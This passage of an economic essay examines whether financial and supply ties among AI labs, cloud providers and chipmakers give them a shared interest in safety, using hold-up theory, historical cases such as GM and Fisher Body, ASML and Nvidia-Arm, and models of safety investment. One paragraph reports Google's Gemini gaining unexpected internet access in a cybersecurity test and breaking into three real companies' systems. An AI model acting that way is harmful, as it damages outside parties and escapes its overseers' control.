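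*The AI investment race*, a 2026 BIS working paper by Rungcharoenkitkul, compares how much firms invest in the race with the level that would be best for society. When he fits his model to company accounts and published deals, the firms invest about 1.5 times that level, rising to about three times where demand is less elastic. Each firm wants to commit early to get a head start, and borrowing and circular stakes help it to do so. The model assumes that the spending produces nothing except a better chance of winning, which is too harsh, since real data centres do useful work.

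Those same stakes make a bust more likely in his model, and a larger boom leads to a deeper bust. AI hardware has few other uses, so firms that must sell it quickly get poor prices, and their losses grow with their debts. One firm's failure can also spread to others, especially where a few firms have most of the links. In that case q is negative, which means a supplier loses more than the failed customer's own orders.

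His result depends on the assumption that a few firms will take most of the revenue. Akimitsu's index for the use of frontier models was as low as it would be if nearly nine equal firms shared the market, which doesn't look like a market with few winners. But companies invest based on their expectations, and they may overspend even if no firm ever becomes dominant.

### Nvidia's shares in November 2026

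The crisis over Nvidia's chief executive is a rough test of how closely these companies' fortunes are tied. On 8 November 2026, the board announced an investigation into Jensen Huang's relationship with a businesswoman alleged to be a Chinese spy. He resigned four days later. Nothing had happened to Nvidia's chips or the foundries that make them, and its new chair said he expected operations and customer commitments to continue without interruption. If Nvidia's suppliers and customers still lost value, investors presumably thought those companies' fortunes depended on Nvidia's.

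On 12 November, share prices moved as a trading tie would predict. CNA's *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia crisis deepens sector selloff* reports that Nvidia fell 7.8 per cent before the market opened. Its customer CoreWeave fell 6 per cent, and Micron, one of its memory suppliers, fell 3.4 per cent. Two rival AI chipmakers gained, AMD by 1.7 per cent and Broadcom by 0.8 per cent, because investors expected them to benefit from Nvidia's troubles.

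Partners' shares fell while competitors' shares rose. The competitors' gains are the most informative part, because general gloom about the AI industry would not explain them.

Even so, CoreWeave had risen more than 27 per cent the day before on good results, so some of its fall may have been investors taking profits. The Democrats had also just swept the midterm elections, including in states opposed to new data centres, and investors feared tighter regulation.

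The picture was less clear by 20 November. Nvidia's shares had fallen more than 29 per cent since the end of October despite strong results, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026). The whole market fell heavily that day. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, was down 4.16 per cent in the afternoon, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA (NVDA) Stock Falls 8.8% Today* (2026), which is also the source of the table's figures for that day.

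| Company | Fall | Fall beyond the index | Fall beyond twice the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 8.8% | 4.6 points | 0.5 points |
| IREN (neocloud) | 13.4% | 9.2 points | 5.1 points |
| SK hynix (memory) | 10.2% | 6.0 points | 1.9 points |
| Coherent (optical parts) | 10.0% | 5.8 points | 1.7 points |

Shares in all three partners fell by more than the market. But shares in volatile technology companies can move twice as much as the index on an ordinary bad day, and the last column allows for this. The adjustment removes most of the extra fall for SK hynix and Coherent, but not for IREN. The factor of two is an assumption, and the three companies may be unusual, since journalists writing about a slide tend to pick the partners whose shares fell furthest.

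The rivals had stopped gaining by then. AMD lost nearly 18 per cent in two sessions, but a short seller had also published claims about its business in China, which AMD denied. The same podcast summary, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia Loses $900 Billion in Seven Sessions as Bear Case Builds* (2026), mentions a 50 per cent drop in what Anthropic charges for its models' output. One analyst took this as a sign that AI companies were losing the power to set prices, which would be bad for every supplier of AI, whoever ran Nvidia.

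Borrowing can also make the shares of AI companies fall together, even when the companies do no business with each other. An investor who has borrowed to buy shares in several of them may have to sell all of those shares when one company's price drops. Realtid mentions a case from July in which losses on concentrated AI investments forced the hedge fund Situational Awareness to sell.

If Huang had been the main cause of the damage, his return should have reversed it. Nvidia's shares jumped 31 per cent on 23 November, after the board reinstated him, but fell 6 per cent and 5 per cent on the next two days, leaving them about 17 per cent above their level before his return. On the second of those days, SK hynix and Micron each lost around 6 per cent, and AMD, Broadcom and the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius also fell, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia stock falls another 5% as AMD, Broadcom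 and Micron shares slide*. Micron had by then lost about half its value since the summer, so much of its decline probably came before anyone was discussing Huang's private life.

I read the first day as modest evidence that Nvidia's partners depend on its fortunes in particular, and the following two weeks as stronger evidence that the whole industry depends on continued spending.

### Shared interests or a shared boom

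A defender of premise 3 can point out that both kinds of exposure are real. Nvidia would lose money if CoreWeave failed and has promised to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, so it has good reason to keep CoreWeave in business. A supplier with shares in a lab also has a reason to care about more than the lab's next order. Partner-fidelity feedback predicts these incentives, and companies have created them within a few years.

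The other reading is that the partners are mostly tied to the same boom. They all gain while money flows in and lose if it stops, so they all want it to continue. But this shared interest doesn't make any of them careful about harming the others.

The readings lead to different predictions about what happens when a lab wants to slow down. OpenAI's additional $100 billion commitment to Amazon comes to just over $1 billion a month if spread evenly over the eight years, while OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month in March 2026. A lab that paused its work for a month could use some of the capacity to serve customers, but it would still have to pay for any that stood idle.

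Amazon would still receive its cloud payments during a short pause, but its shares in OpenAI could lose value if a competitor moved ahead. The stake therefore gives Amazon one more reason to object to delay than an ordinary cloud supplier has. It also gives Amazon a reason to want to avoid an accident that ruined OpenAI, though how much of an accident's cost would reach a supplier is a separate question. The cost of delay is easier to foresee than that of an accident and would begin in the first month.

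## Bargaining and merger between firms that need each other

Premise 4 is that tied fortunes restrain conflict and favour integration. The male-sterile plants mentioned earlier count against the claim that they restrain conflict, since mitochondrial genes shut down pollen production even though the mitochondria and the plant depend completely on each other. Plants pass on nuclear genes through pollen as well as seeds, so natural selection favours nuclear genes that restore pollen production. Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, report that many species with this kind of sterility have evolved such restorer genes.

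A partnership can also look harmonious despite a conflict, because one side is blocking the other. If the sterility gene and the restorer gene that blocks it have both spread to every plant, all the plants make pollen. According to *Cytonuclear Genetic Incompatibilities in Plant Speciation*, the sterility then reappears only in crosses with plants that lack the restorer.

This conflict is partly a side effect of inheriting mitochondria from only one parent, as most species do. Bourke credits this arrangement with controlling a different conflict, between the nucleus and the organelles. But when mitochondria are inherited through the mother, pollen can't spread their genes.

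### How dependence invites hold-up

Firms that need each other have a similar conflict over price. In its sharpest form, which economists call hold-up, one firm uses its partner's dependence to extract better terms after the partner has made investments that are worth little elsewhere. The word first meant the armed robbery of travellers. By the early twentieth century, Americans also used it for hard bargaining that was legal but close to extortion, according to *The holdup game* (Brooks, 2020).

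The economist Oliver Williamson described how a buyer and a supplier become dependent on each other. Before signing a contract, the buyer can choose among several suppliers. The chosen supplier then builds equipment for this buyer, and the buyer designs its product around what the equipment makes. By the time the contract is up for renewal, neither can easily leave.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, introduced the term "appropriable quasi-rent" for the part of an investment's return that a partner could take without making the investor walk away. Suppose a supplier can build a packaging line for 100, designed around one customer's chip. The output is worth 160 to that customer, which has no other source, and 20 to anyone else. They agree on a price of 120, so the supplier expects to gain 20 and the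 customer 40.

Once the line is running, the supplier has already spent the 100 and is better off accepting any price above 20 than leaving. The customer could therefore push the price from the agreed 120 down to almost 20. If it reopens the deal and they settle halfway between 20 and 160, the price falls to 90 and the supplier loses 10 overall. A supplier that expects this won't build the line, so the 60 of value it would have created is lost. This lost investment is often the main harm from hold-up.

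A contract that fixed the price at 120 would help, but it might not cover a redesign, a surge in orders or a new factory. The customer is also exposed. If it has launched a product that needs this part and a replacement would take two years, the supplier can demand more than 120. Greater mutual dependence makes a split more damaging for both firms, but it also lets each demand more by threatening to leave.

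Klein and colleagues thought that as these quasi-rents grow, the costs of contracting usually rise faster than the costs of merging, so firms that depend heavily on each other should be more likely to merge. This is the closest argument in economics to the second half of premise 4, but it reverses the reasoning, since the firms merge because dependence has made conflict between them expensive.

### What ownership changes

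Grossman and Hart (1986) argue that a merger can help, even though the same people still have to work together, because ownership settles who decides whatever the contract leaves out. They call the rights to make these decisions residual rights of control. If one firm buys the other's rights, the managers who lose control have less reason to invest effort in the business.

Suppose the supplier could spend 10 to improve its process, which would add 24 of value, and the customer could spend 20 to improve its design, which would add 36. If the firms are separate, they have to bargain over the added value, and each keeps half of what its own improvement adds. The supplier invests because it would get 12 for spending 10, but the customer doesn't because it would get only 18 for spending 20.

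If the customer buys the supplier, it controls the equipment and can insist on, say, three quarters of any gain. It would now receive 27 from improving the design, which costs it 20, so it makes the improvement. The supplier's managers would receive only 6 from improving the process, which would cost them 10, so they leave it as it is.

| | Process improved | Design improved | Gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
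| Separate firms | Yes | No | 14 |
| Customer owns supplier | No | Yes | 16 |

In this example, the merger is only just worth making. If the better design added 30 instead of 36, the merged firm would gain 10 and the partners should stay separate. Grossman and Hart's rule is that one firm should buy another when control improves the buyer's management more than losing control harms the seller's. Whether firms should merge doesn't depend only on how much they need each other, because two equally dependent pairs can differ in whose effort matters more.

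### General Motors and Fisher Body

The standard example of hold-up concerns General Motors (GM) and Fisher Body, a Detroit company that made car bodies. Closed metal bodies required specialised stamping machines. According to Klein and colleagues, GM signed a ten-year contract in 1919 to persuade Fisher Body to invest in them. GM agreed to buy nearly all its closed bodies from the company at cost plus 17.6 per cent. Demand for closed cars then rose sharply. In their account, Fisher Body charged too much and refused to put its plants beside GM's, until GM found the relationship intolerable and bought the company in 1926. Klein later added that Fisher Body used too much labour because the contract paid it an extra 17.6 cents for every dollar it spent.

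In *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, Ronald Coase (2000) checked this account against court records and company papers and found that much of it was wrong. GM had already bought 60 per cent of Fisher Body in 1919, paying $92 each for 300,000 shares, and acquired only the remaining 40 per cent in 1926. Fisher Body built eight body plants between 1922 and 1925, all near GM plants.

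Coase also thought it implausible that the Fisher brothers would deliberately waste GM's money. Fred Fisher joined GM's board in 1921, and Lawrence Fisher became head of its Cadillac division in 1925. The incentive to do so was also weaker than 17.6 cents on the dollar, because GM owned 60 per cent of the shares and only about 7 of those cents would have gone to anyone else.

GM's majority stake in Fisher Body gave it little power. For five years its shares were held in a voting trust that could act only if all four trustees agreed, and Fisher Body's side chose two of them. GM named half the directors but only two of the seven members of the committee that ran operations. Lawrence Fisher later agreed with a lawyer's description of the arrangement as a "trial marriage".

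Klein has conceded that Fisher Body built beside GM's plants, but still maintains that there was a hold-up. *Asset specificity and holdups* (Klein, 2009) distinguishes what a firm threatens to do from how the hold-up succeeds. Fisher Body could threaten not to build beside GM's plants, win better terms, and then build there after all. On this reading, one firm may have extracted better terms from the other even if the result was efficient.

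That is logically sound, but it makes hold-up hard to detect, since the evidence has to come from the negotiated terms. In this case, minutes of a 1922 meeting record an agreement that GM would own certain plants and lease them to Fisher Body. GM's payment for the plants could be the result of a hold-up, or it could be normal practice, since Coase had learned on his travels that customers usually paid for equipment that only they could use.

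The best candidate for a hold-up is a 1925 dispute in which GM wanted Fisher Body to build a large plant in Flint, next to its Buick factory, and the Fishers wanted to expand in Detroit. The contract didn't say where plants should go or who should pay for them. Brooks, who had been Coase's research assistant, points out that Fisher Body had good reasons to resist. Its Detroit operations also supplied other carmakers, including Hudson and Chrysler, whose new closed models were taking customers from GM. Klein calls the episode a hold-up, while Coase called it a normal business dispute.

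For premise 4, the label matters less than the facts both sides accept. The firms had a ten-year contract, a 60 per cent shareholding and shared directors, yet they still disagreed over a plant because one of them had other customers to serve. The 1926 merger ended the disagreement in GM's favour. The Flint plant opened that November, and the Detroit plant closed the following year. Brooks notes that moving production to Flint also benefited GM by raising its rivals' costs, so resolving the dispute between the two firms may have harmed others.

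The merger may not have ended the bargaining. According to Brooks, the sociologist Robert Freeland argued that the Fisher brothers did not hold up GM before 1926 but did so afterwards as its employees, because GM needed their skills. This fits Grossman and Hart's view that ownership changes each side's bargaining position without making their interests the same. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, also reject the hold-up account of the earlier period and describe a working relationship based on trust.

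### Why partners keep their word without merging

Coase considered the danger of hold-up in 1932 and found businessmen unimpressed by it. One of his examples was A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee company that made car frames. GM was its main customer, and much of its highly automated plant was useful only for GM's cars. The two companies stayed separate and worked together harmoniously for decades, although the theory implies that one should have bought the other.

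The usual explanation is that cheating a partner once can cost a firm all the business it would have done with that partner later. Let G be the one-time gain from cheating, and v the yearly value of the relationship over the firm's best alternative. Let δ be what a gain one year from now is worth today. If cheating ends the relationship, the firm loses v next year, the year after and so on, which today is worth δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on. The firm therefore keeps its word when

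G ≤ δ / (1 − δ) × v

With δ at 0.9, a relationship with a yearly value of 1 deters any temptation up to 9. This is the best case for premise 4, because v is larger when a firm's alternatives are worse, so a more dependent firm has more to lose by cheating. If the firm finds a second supplier that cuts v to 0.2, the relationship deters temptations only up to 1.8. The in-house chips and second cloud contracts described earlier therefore reduce a firm's exposure to hold-up, but they also reduce what it would lose by breaking a promise.

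The value of δ depends on interest rates and on how long the firms expect to go on trading. A 5 per cent interest rate and a 5 per cent yearly chance that the relationship ends give a δ of about 0.9. If that chance rises to 30 per cent, perhaps because the product is becoming obsolete, δ falls to about 0.67. A firm that gains 1 a year from the relationship will then keep a promise only if breaking it would gain the firm no more than about 2. Firms therefore have the least reason to keep promises made during a boom when they start to expect the boom to end.

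The condition has to hold for both partners, and the partner that needs the other less is usually easier to tempt. If the buyer's v is 1 and the supplier's is 0.2, the buyer is reliable against temptations of up to 9 and the supplier only up to 1.8. The buyer can make the supplier more reliable by paying it 0.3 a year more than it has to, for as long as the supplier behaves. This changes the buyer's limit to 6.3 and the supplier's to 4.5. Some apparent generosity between unequal partners may therefore be a payment for reliability.

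Repeated dealing deters only misconduct that the partner minds and can observe. If the partner would notice a breach only one time in three, the largest temptation that a relationship with v = 1 can deter falls from 9 to 3. If the partner doesn't mind the misconduct, the limit is zero, however valuable the relationship is. A carmaker may stop buying from a supplier that delivers cracked frames, but it has no commercial reason to drop one that pollutes a river neither of them uses.

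### Evidence from mergers and carmakers

Researchers measure the dependence between two partners with two numbers. Joint dependence is the sum of each partner's dependence on the other, and dependence asymmetry is the difference. A pair that scores 5 and 5 has the same joint dependence as a pair that scores 9 and 1, but the first pair has an asymmetry of 0 and the second has an asymmetry of 8.

Casciaro and Piskorski (2005) separated mutual dependence from power imbalance in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption*, a study of mergers between American public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. Mutual dependence was a key driver of mergers, while power imbalance was an obstacle. A weak firm has a motive to merge with a strong one to end its exposure, but the strong firm profits from the imbalance and can refuse. When the two firms depend heavily on each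 other, the weaker one is better able to overcome that resistance.

This supports premise 4 for balanced pairs and counts against it for lopsided ones, which are common in the AI supply chain. *Merger Strategies as a Response to Bilateral Market Power*, an older study of 1,976 mergers in 11 manufacturing industries, suggests how firms in lopsided pairs behave. It concluded that powerful firms are likely to prefer quasi-integration, or influence over a partner without full ownership, while weaker firms were more likely to integrate vertically or expand.

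Gulati and Sytch (2007) asked whether dependence improves relationships between firms that remain separate. They listed 120 car components and surveyed the buyers responsible for them at Ford and Chrysler. Each buyer described the two largest suppliers of one component, including how hard it would be to switch and how much the supplier would suffer if the carmaker left. After removing incomplete answers and parts made in-house, they had data on 151 relationships with 113 suppliers.

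The buyers also rated each supplier against the best alternative on matters such as price, quality and defects. The table gives the estimated effect on this seven-point rating of a one-point rise in each measure of dependence.

| Measure | Effect on the carmaker's rating | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Joint dependence | +0.570 | Yes |
| Carmaker's advantage | −0.295 | Yes |
| Supplier's advantage | +0.210 | No |

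A typical difference in joint dependence (one standard deviation) corresponds to about half a point on the rating. The second row surprised Gulati and Sytch, who had expected carmakers to do better where they had the upper hand. A possible reason is that unfairness makes partners trade less and gain less from trading, as Piskorski and Casciaro argue. The stronger firm can then take a larger share and still earn less, since four fifths of a surplus of 50 is 40, while half of a surplus of 100 is 50. Piskorski and Casciaro report support for their argument in the profits of American industries from 1977 to 1992.

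Satisfied buyers may also give a supplier more business and so become more dependent on it. Gulati and Sytch used a statistical method that estimates influence in both directions at once, but it relies on assumptions they couldn't fully test with their data. They also didn't survey the suppliers, who might have described the relationships differently.

Joint dependence seems to have worked partly through shared design work and better information, but it had no significant link with trust. The rating left out conflict, because the questions about disagreements and difficult negotiations formed a separate scale. The study is good evidence that mutually dependent firms deliver better parts, which the buyer values and can inspect, but it doesn't show that they quarrel less.

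### ASML, its customers and its suppliers

In 2012, the extreme ultraviolet machines that ASML now sells were behind schedule, and only a few chipmakers would ever be able to use them. If ASML paid for all the research, it would then have to bargain with a few powerful buyers. If one chipmaker paid instead, its competitors would benefit without contributing. Symbionts that share a host have a similar problem, because each does best by leaving the work to the others.

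ASML invited its largest customers to buy shares in the company and jointly fund its research. Intel took 15 per cent of the company, TSMC 5 per cent and Samsung 3 per cent, for a total of €3.85 billion. Separately, the three promised €1.38 billion over five years for research on extreme ultraviolet lithography and on machines that could handle larger wafers, 450 millimetres across (ASML, 2012).

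Only the chipmakers' €1.38 billion paid for research. Their other €3.85 billion bought shares in ASML, and with them a share of its future profits. ASML (2012) planned to return all the proceeds of the share sale to its other shareholders. A customer that helps to develop a better machine can expect to pay a high price for it later. Intel's 15 per cent stake gave it a little protection against high prices, because it would own 15 cents of every extra euro of profit that ASML made.

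The shares gave the customers almost no control. ASML (2012) explained that Dutch foundations held them for the customers and that nobody could vote them except in exceptional circumstances. The customers didn't get exclusive machines either. ASML quoted its chief executive at the time, Eric Meurice, as saying that the technologies would benefit the whole industry and were "not restricted to our Co-Investment partners".

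TSMC sold its stake in ASML in 2015, Intel had sold its stake by 2018, and Samsung sold its last shares in 2023. By then, the industry had shelved the larger wafers, but chipmakers were using extreme ultraviolet machines in mass production and depended on ASML more than ever. The stakes had helped to finance a risky technology, but ASML and these customers didn't need them to keep trading.

ASML went further with some of its own suppliers. The biggest technical obstacle was making a light source bright enough to print wafers quickly, which the American company Cymer was developing. ASML agreed in 2012 to buy Cymer for about €1.95 billion and completed the purchase the next year. Cymer also supplied light sources for older kinds of lithography to ASML's competitors Nikon and Canon, and ASML promised to keep that business open to all customers.

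ASML invested in its optics supplier, Zeiss, but did not merge with it. In 2016, ASML agreed to pay €1 billion for 24.9 per cent of Zeiss's semiconductor subsidiary and to contribute about €760 million over six years to research, equipment and other investment. TRUMPF, which supplies the lasers, remained a separate company under contract.

ASML depended critically on all three suppliers, so dependence alone can't explain why it bought one, took a minority stake in another and signed contracts with the third. Grossman and Hart's theory may explain the difference. Cymer's work was delaying ASML's whole programme, so control was worth a lot to ASML. Zeiss had optical skills that ASML couldn't have directed better than Zeiss did, and a takeover might have weakened Zeiss managers' incentive to develop them. This explanation fits the facts, but it was made with hindsight. The foundation that owns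 Zeiss may also never have been willing to sell.

### Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm

The British company Arm designs processor technology and licenses it to chipmakers worldwide. In September 2020, Nvidia agreed to buy Arm from the Japanese investment company SoftBank for $40 billion. Nvidia was one of Arm's licensees, but so were many of Nvidia's competitors.

The deal would have ended any bargaining between Nvidia and Arm, but it would have put Arm's other customers at risk of hold-up. Companies that had spent years designing products around Arm's technology would have had to get it from a rival, which could raise the price, delay new versions or learn their plans. Several large licensees objected, reportedly including Qualcomm, Microsoft and Google. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal in December 2021, and the British and European authorities opened in-depth investigations.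 Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the deal in February 2022.

Customers can resist a merger without help from regulators. *Resource Dependence Dynamics* found that mergers between advertising agencies triggered reactions from clients the agencies shared. It had predicted that these clients would withdraw, depending partly on their alternatives. Arm's licensees had few good alternatives in the short term, which may be why they turned to regulators.

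Nvidia kept a 20-year licence to Arm's technology and built data-centre processors with it, so it got much of what it needed without owning Arm. When Arm sold shares to the public in 2023, customers and partners including Nvidia, TSMC, Samsung, Intel, Apple and Google agreed to buy small amounts. As at ASML, competing companies came to own small stakes in a shared supplier that none of them controlled.

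### How far integration usually goes

These cases support a weaker version of premise 4. Dependence pushes firms towards integration, but usually only as far as long contracts, payments for the partner's equipment or research, and minority stakes with little control. Full mergers happened where one customer cared about a supplier much more than the supplier's other customers did, or where the buyer could keep those customers supplied.

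| Partners | Arrangement | Buyer's control | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM and Fisher Body, 1919 | Ten-year contract and 60% of shares | Limited for five years | Supply of car bodies |
| GM and Fisher Body, 1926 | Merger | Full | Location and expansion of plants |
| Chipmakers and ASML | Research funding and 23% of shares | Almost none | New lithography machines |
| ASML and Cymer | Merger | Full | Light sources |
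| ASML and Zeiss | Funding and 24.9% of a subsidiary | Minority | Optics |
| Nvidia and Arm | Failed merger, then a licence | None | Processor designs |

The list over-represents dramatic cases, because historians and regulators rarely examine a supplier and a customer that renew their contract every few years. Including those relationships would make mergers look even rarer.

The most common reason integration stays partial is that the supplier also serves the buyer's competitors. Fisher Body served Hudson and Chrysler, Arm served Nvidia's competitors, and ASML sold to three competing chipmakers. TSMC likewise supplies competing chip designers, and one that tried to buy it would alarm all the others.

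In every case in the table, the firms bargained over capacity or technology, such as a body plant beside an assembly line, a brighter light source or a processor licence. The paying firm wanted these things for its own business and could check them once it had them.

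## Whether the firms' joint interest includes safety

Premise 5 is that safety is among the interests the firms share. This wouldn't follow even if dependence made them act like a single organism, because an organism whose parts cooperate perfectly can still harm others. Aphids, for example, feed on plant sap, which contains too little of several amino acids for an insect to live on. *Buchnera* bacteria make up the shortfall, which allows aphids to live on bean plants, so better cooperation between the two partners is worse for the plant.

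Aphids bear a little of the damage themselves, since a dying plant feeds fewer of them. But a crowded colony produces winged young that fly to other plants, so natural selection only weakly favors aphids that spare the plant they are on.

Even firms that act as one consider only the harm that comes back to them as damages, fines or lost sales. Suppose an accident would do 100 units of harm, of which a lab bears 10, its cloud provider 5, its chip supplier 5 and people outside the industry 80. If a safeguard against the accident costs 8, the lab would buy it alone. If it costs 15, no single firm would buy it, but the three together would, because it would save them 20. If it costs 50, the three wouldn't buy it even if they merged, although it would prevent 100 units of harm.

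### Three kinds of harm

Whether dependence gives firms a reason to prevent a harm depends on who suffers it.

| Who suffers | Example | Reason that dependence gives to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A partner | A thief copies a lab's model from a cloud provider's data centre | Strong, because each loses when the other does |
| The whole industry | An accident leads to strict regulation or frightens customers away | Moderate, because each firm bears only part of the cost |
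| Outsiders | A criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers | None, except where the cost returns to the firms |

If a model is stolen, the lab loses its most valuable product, its cloud provider loses its reputation for security, and the thief may use the model against the public. Preventing theft therefore protects the public as well as the two firms. But the firms can guard a model perfectly against thieves and still sell it to a customer who misuses it.

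Google confirmed that its Gemini model unexpectedly gained internet access during a cybersecurity test and entered the systems of three real companies, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. Google said that Gemini stopped each intrusion when it recognised that the systems were real. Google's commercial reason to prevent such intrusions depends on how much of the harm falls on Google itself, and its need for TSMC to make its chips doesn't strengthen that reason.

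### Safety that customers pay for

The firms bear some of the harm from unsafe products, because customers prefer products that don't endanger or embarrass them. According to Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects this effect to be strong enough that labs will fall behind if they neglect alignment, the work of making a model act as people intend.

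Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model two firms that share the revenue from safety. A developer builds a general model and brings it to safety level β₀. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening, and raises its safety to β₁. In the simplest version, their profits are

Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

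Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of each firm's contribution. The table uses the invented values r = 2, δ = 0.5 and c₀ = c₁ = 0.5.

| Arrangement | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 each |
| Specialist must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 and 0.32 |
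| Developer must reach 1.2, specialist 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.68 each |
| The two merge | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 in total |

Without rules, each firm pays the full cost of its own contribution but gets only half the revenue, so both contribute too little. A merged firm gets all the revenue and doubles the product's safety. Integration helps with this kind of safety, which supports premise 5.

The second row shows the backfiring that the paper's title refers to. Once the law forces the specialist to reach 1.6, the developer can stop contributing, and the final product is less safe than it was without the law. Minimum standards for both firms leave each of them better off than having no rules, so partners that share an interest in safety may still need an outside rule to act on it.

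*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) doesn't find this backfiring in a model with different assumptions about the cost of safety. There, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training. Only the agencies suffer directly when the chatbot gives unqualified advice, but the provider can charge them more for a safer AI model.

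The provider may still spend too little, because bargaining leaves it with only part of the gain. Suppose it gets half and charges a fixed subscription, and the usefulness of its safety data to the agencies is proportional to the square root of the quantity of data. As long as the agencies also invest, the provider spends about a quarter of what would maximise the industry's profit.

The competing agencies, by contrast, spend more on safety than they would if they coordinated. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, which is no gain to the agencies as a group. In Tsoy's model, competition multiplies an agency's return on reducing its accident costs by

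(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, is how similar their products are. With four agencies and γ at 0.5, competition doubles the return.

In these models, joining firms in different layers can increase spending on safety, while coordination between rivals can reduce it. But both models are about safety that earns revenue or saves the firms money. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and his main measure of welfare doesn't count the harm that accidents do to consumers. The results apply well to a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, but much less well to an accident whose victims never bought anything from the firms.

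### A supplier's calculation

A chip supplier's customers pay for computing power, whether or not a lab tests its models carefully. Suppose a lab is considering a shortcut, such as releasing a model before it has finished testing. The supplier's expected profit changes by

s(G − L) + mΔQ − R

Here s is the supplier's stake in the lab, G is what the lab gains from the shortcut, and L is the lab's expected loss from accidents. m is the supplier's profit margin, ΔQ is its extra sales, and R is its expected loss from a reaction against the whole industry.

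The numbers below are invented. The supplier owns 5 per cent of the lab. The shortcut earns the lab $2 billion but costs it $6 billion, and brings the supplier $1 billion of extra sales at a 60 per cent margin.

| Change in the supplier's profit | Without a reaction | With a reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Its share of the lab's net loss | −$0.2 billion | −$0.2 billion |
| Profit on extra sales | +$0.6 billion | +$0.6 billion |
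| Expected loss from a reaction | 0 | −$0.5 billion |
| Total | +$0.4 billion | −$0.1 billion |

A lab that knew these figures would reject the shortcut, because it would lose $4 billion by taking it. But the lab might underestimate the danger, or accept it for fear of falling behind a rival. Without an industry-wide reaction, the supplier has no commercial reason to dissuade the lab unless the supplier owns more than 15 per cent of the lab.

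The formula doesn't include harm to outsiders. An accident could cost bystanders $1 billion or $100 billion, and the supplier's result would be the same unless some of that cost reached the lab through L or the supplier through R.

The supplier's gain also depends on its margin. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8 per cent in the quarter to October 2026. At that margin, the supplier in the example would gain about $0.05 billion even with the reaction. Gross margin excludes research and office costs, but selling more of an existing chip adds little to them.

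### What investors expected from a slowdown

Share prices on Monday 14 September 2026 suggest that investors expected slower AI development to hurt suppliers most. The weekend before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development of frontier AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had backed him. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that chipmakers' shares fell on Monday morning, while Alphabet (Google's parent company) rose almost 2 per cent, Microsoft 1.6 per cent and Meta 1.4 per cent. Amazon, however, fell 1.6 per cent.

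Roytburg quotes Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, who explains that if progress slowed, the hyperscalers could stop building data centres and collect the returns from those they had already built, whereas Nvidia needs them to keep buying.

Nvidia closed down 3.4 per cent, Micron 5.3 per cent and ASML 7.3 per cent, according to *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经. ASML's larger fall makes sense because demand for new machines depends on how fast chip production is growing. A factory with 100 machines that replaces 10 each year and expands by 20 per cent buys 30 machines. If its growth slows to 10 per cent, it buys only 20, so the machine maker loses a third of its sales even though the factory is still growing.

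The market was also reacting that day to oil above $108 a barrel and expectations of another rise in interest rates. These might explain a general fall, but they don't easily explain why three of the biggest buyers of chips gained. An analyst at SemiAnalysis predicted no "material slowdown", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Even in a slowdown, labs could have kept serving customers with their existing models.

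Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejected a slowdown later that week. In an interview covered in CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026), he argued that "we should go as fast as we can", whatever others do. He has also said that a company shouldn't release a product unless it is confident the product is safe, and that it should pause and fix the problem if it is losing control of its AI. But Business Today reports that he considers market forces sufficient and sees no need for new laws.

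Huang may sincerely believe this, and his advice to labs is sensible. But it leaves the decision to each lab, including one that has underestimated L.

Some dangers could even increase a chip supplier's sales. 第一财经 reports that Huang expects cybersecurity to become one of AI's next main uses, because AI speeds up attacks and companies will need AI tools to defend themselves. An attack that harms outsiders could then raise ΔQ as well as R.

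### How a merger can increase output

Premise 4 favours integration, but integration can also speed up the work that creates the risk. Take a chip designer that is the only supplier of a cloud provider, which in turn is the only seller of computing power. Neither has any costs. Customers buy a quantity Q at the price

P = 1 − Q

If the designer charges w per unit, the provider earns (1 − Q − w)Q from selling Q units, so it does best by selling (1 − w)/2. The designer anticipates this and sets w at 1/2, which maximizes its own earnings of w(1 − w)/2. The provider then sells 1/4 of a unit at a price of 3/4.

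A merged firm earns Q(1 − Q), which is highest when it sells 1/2 of a unit at a price of 1/2. The merger doubles output, lowers the price and raises the firms' joint profit from 3/16 to 1/4. Joint profit is lower when the firms are separate because each adds its own mark-up and ignores the sales that the other loses as a result.

The merger benefits both customers and firms, but it also doubles any harm proportional to output. If each unit sold does harm h to outsiders, the merger does more harm than good when h is greater than 5/8, because customers and firms together gain 5/32 while output rises from 1/4 to 1/2. More computing power need not mean more harm, since a lab could use it for safety tests.

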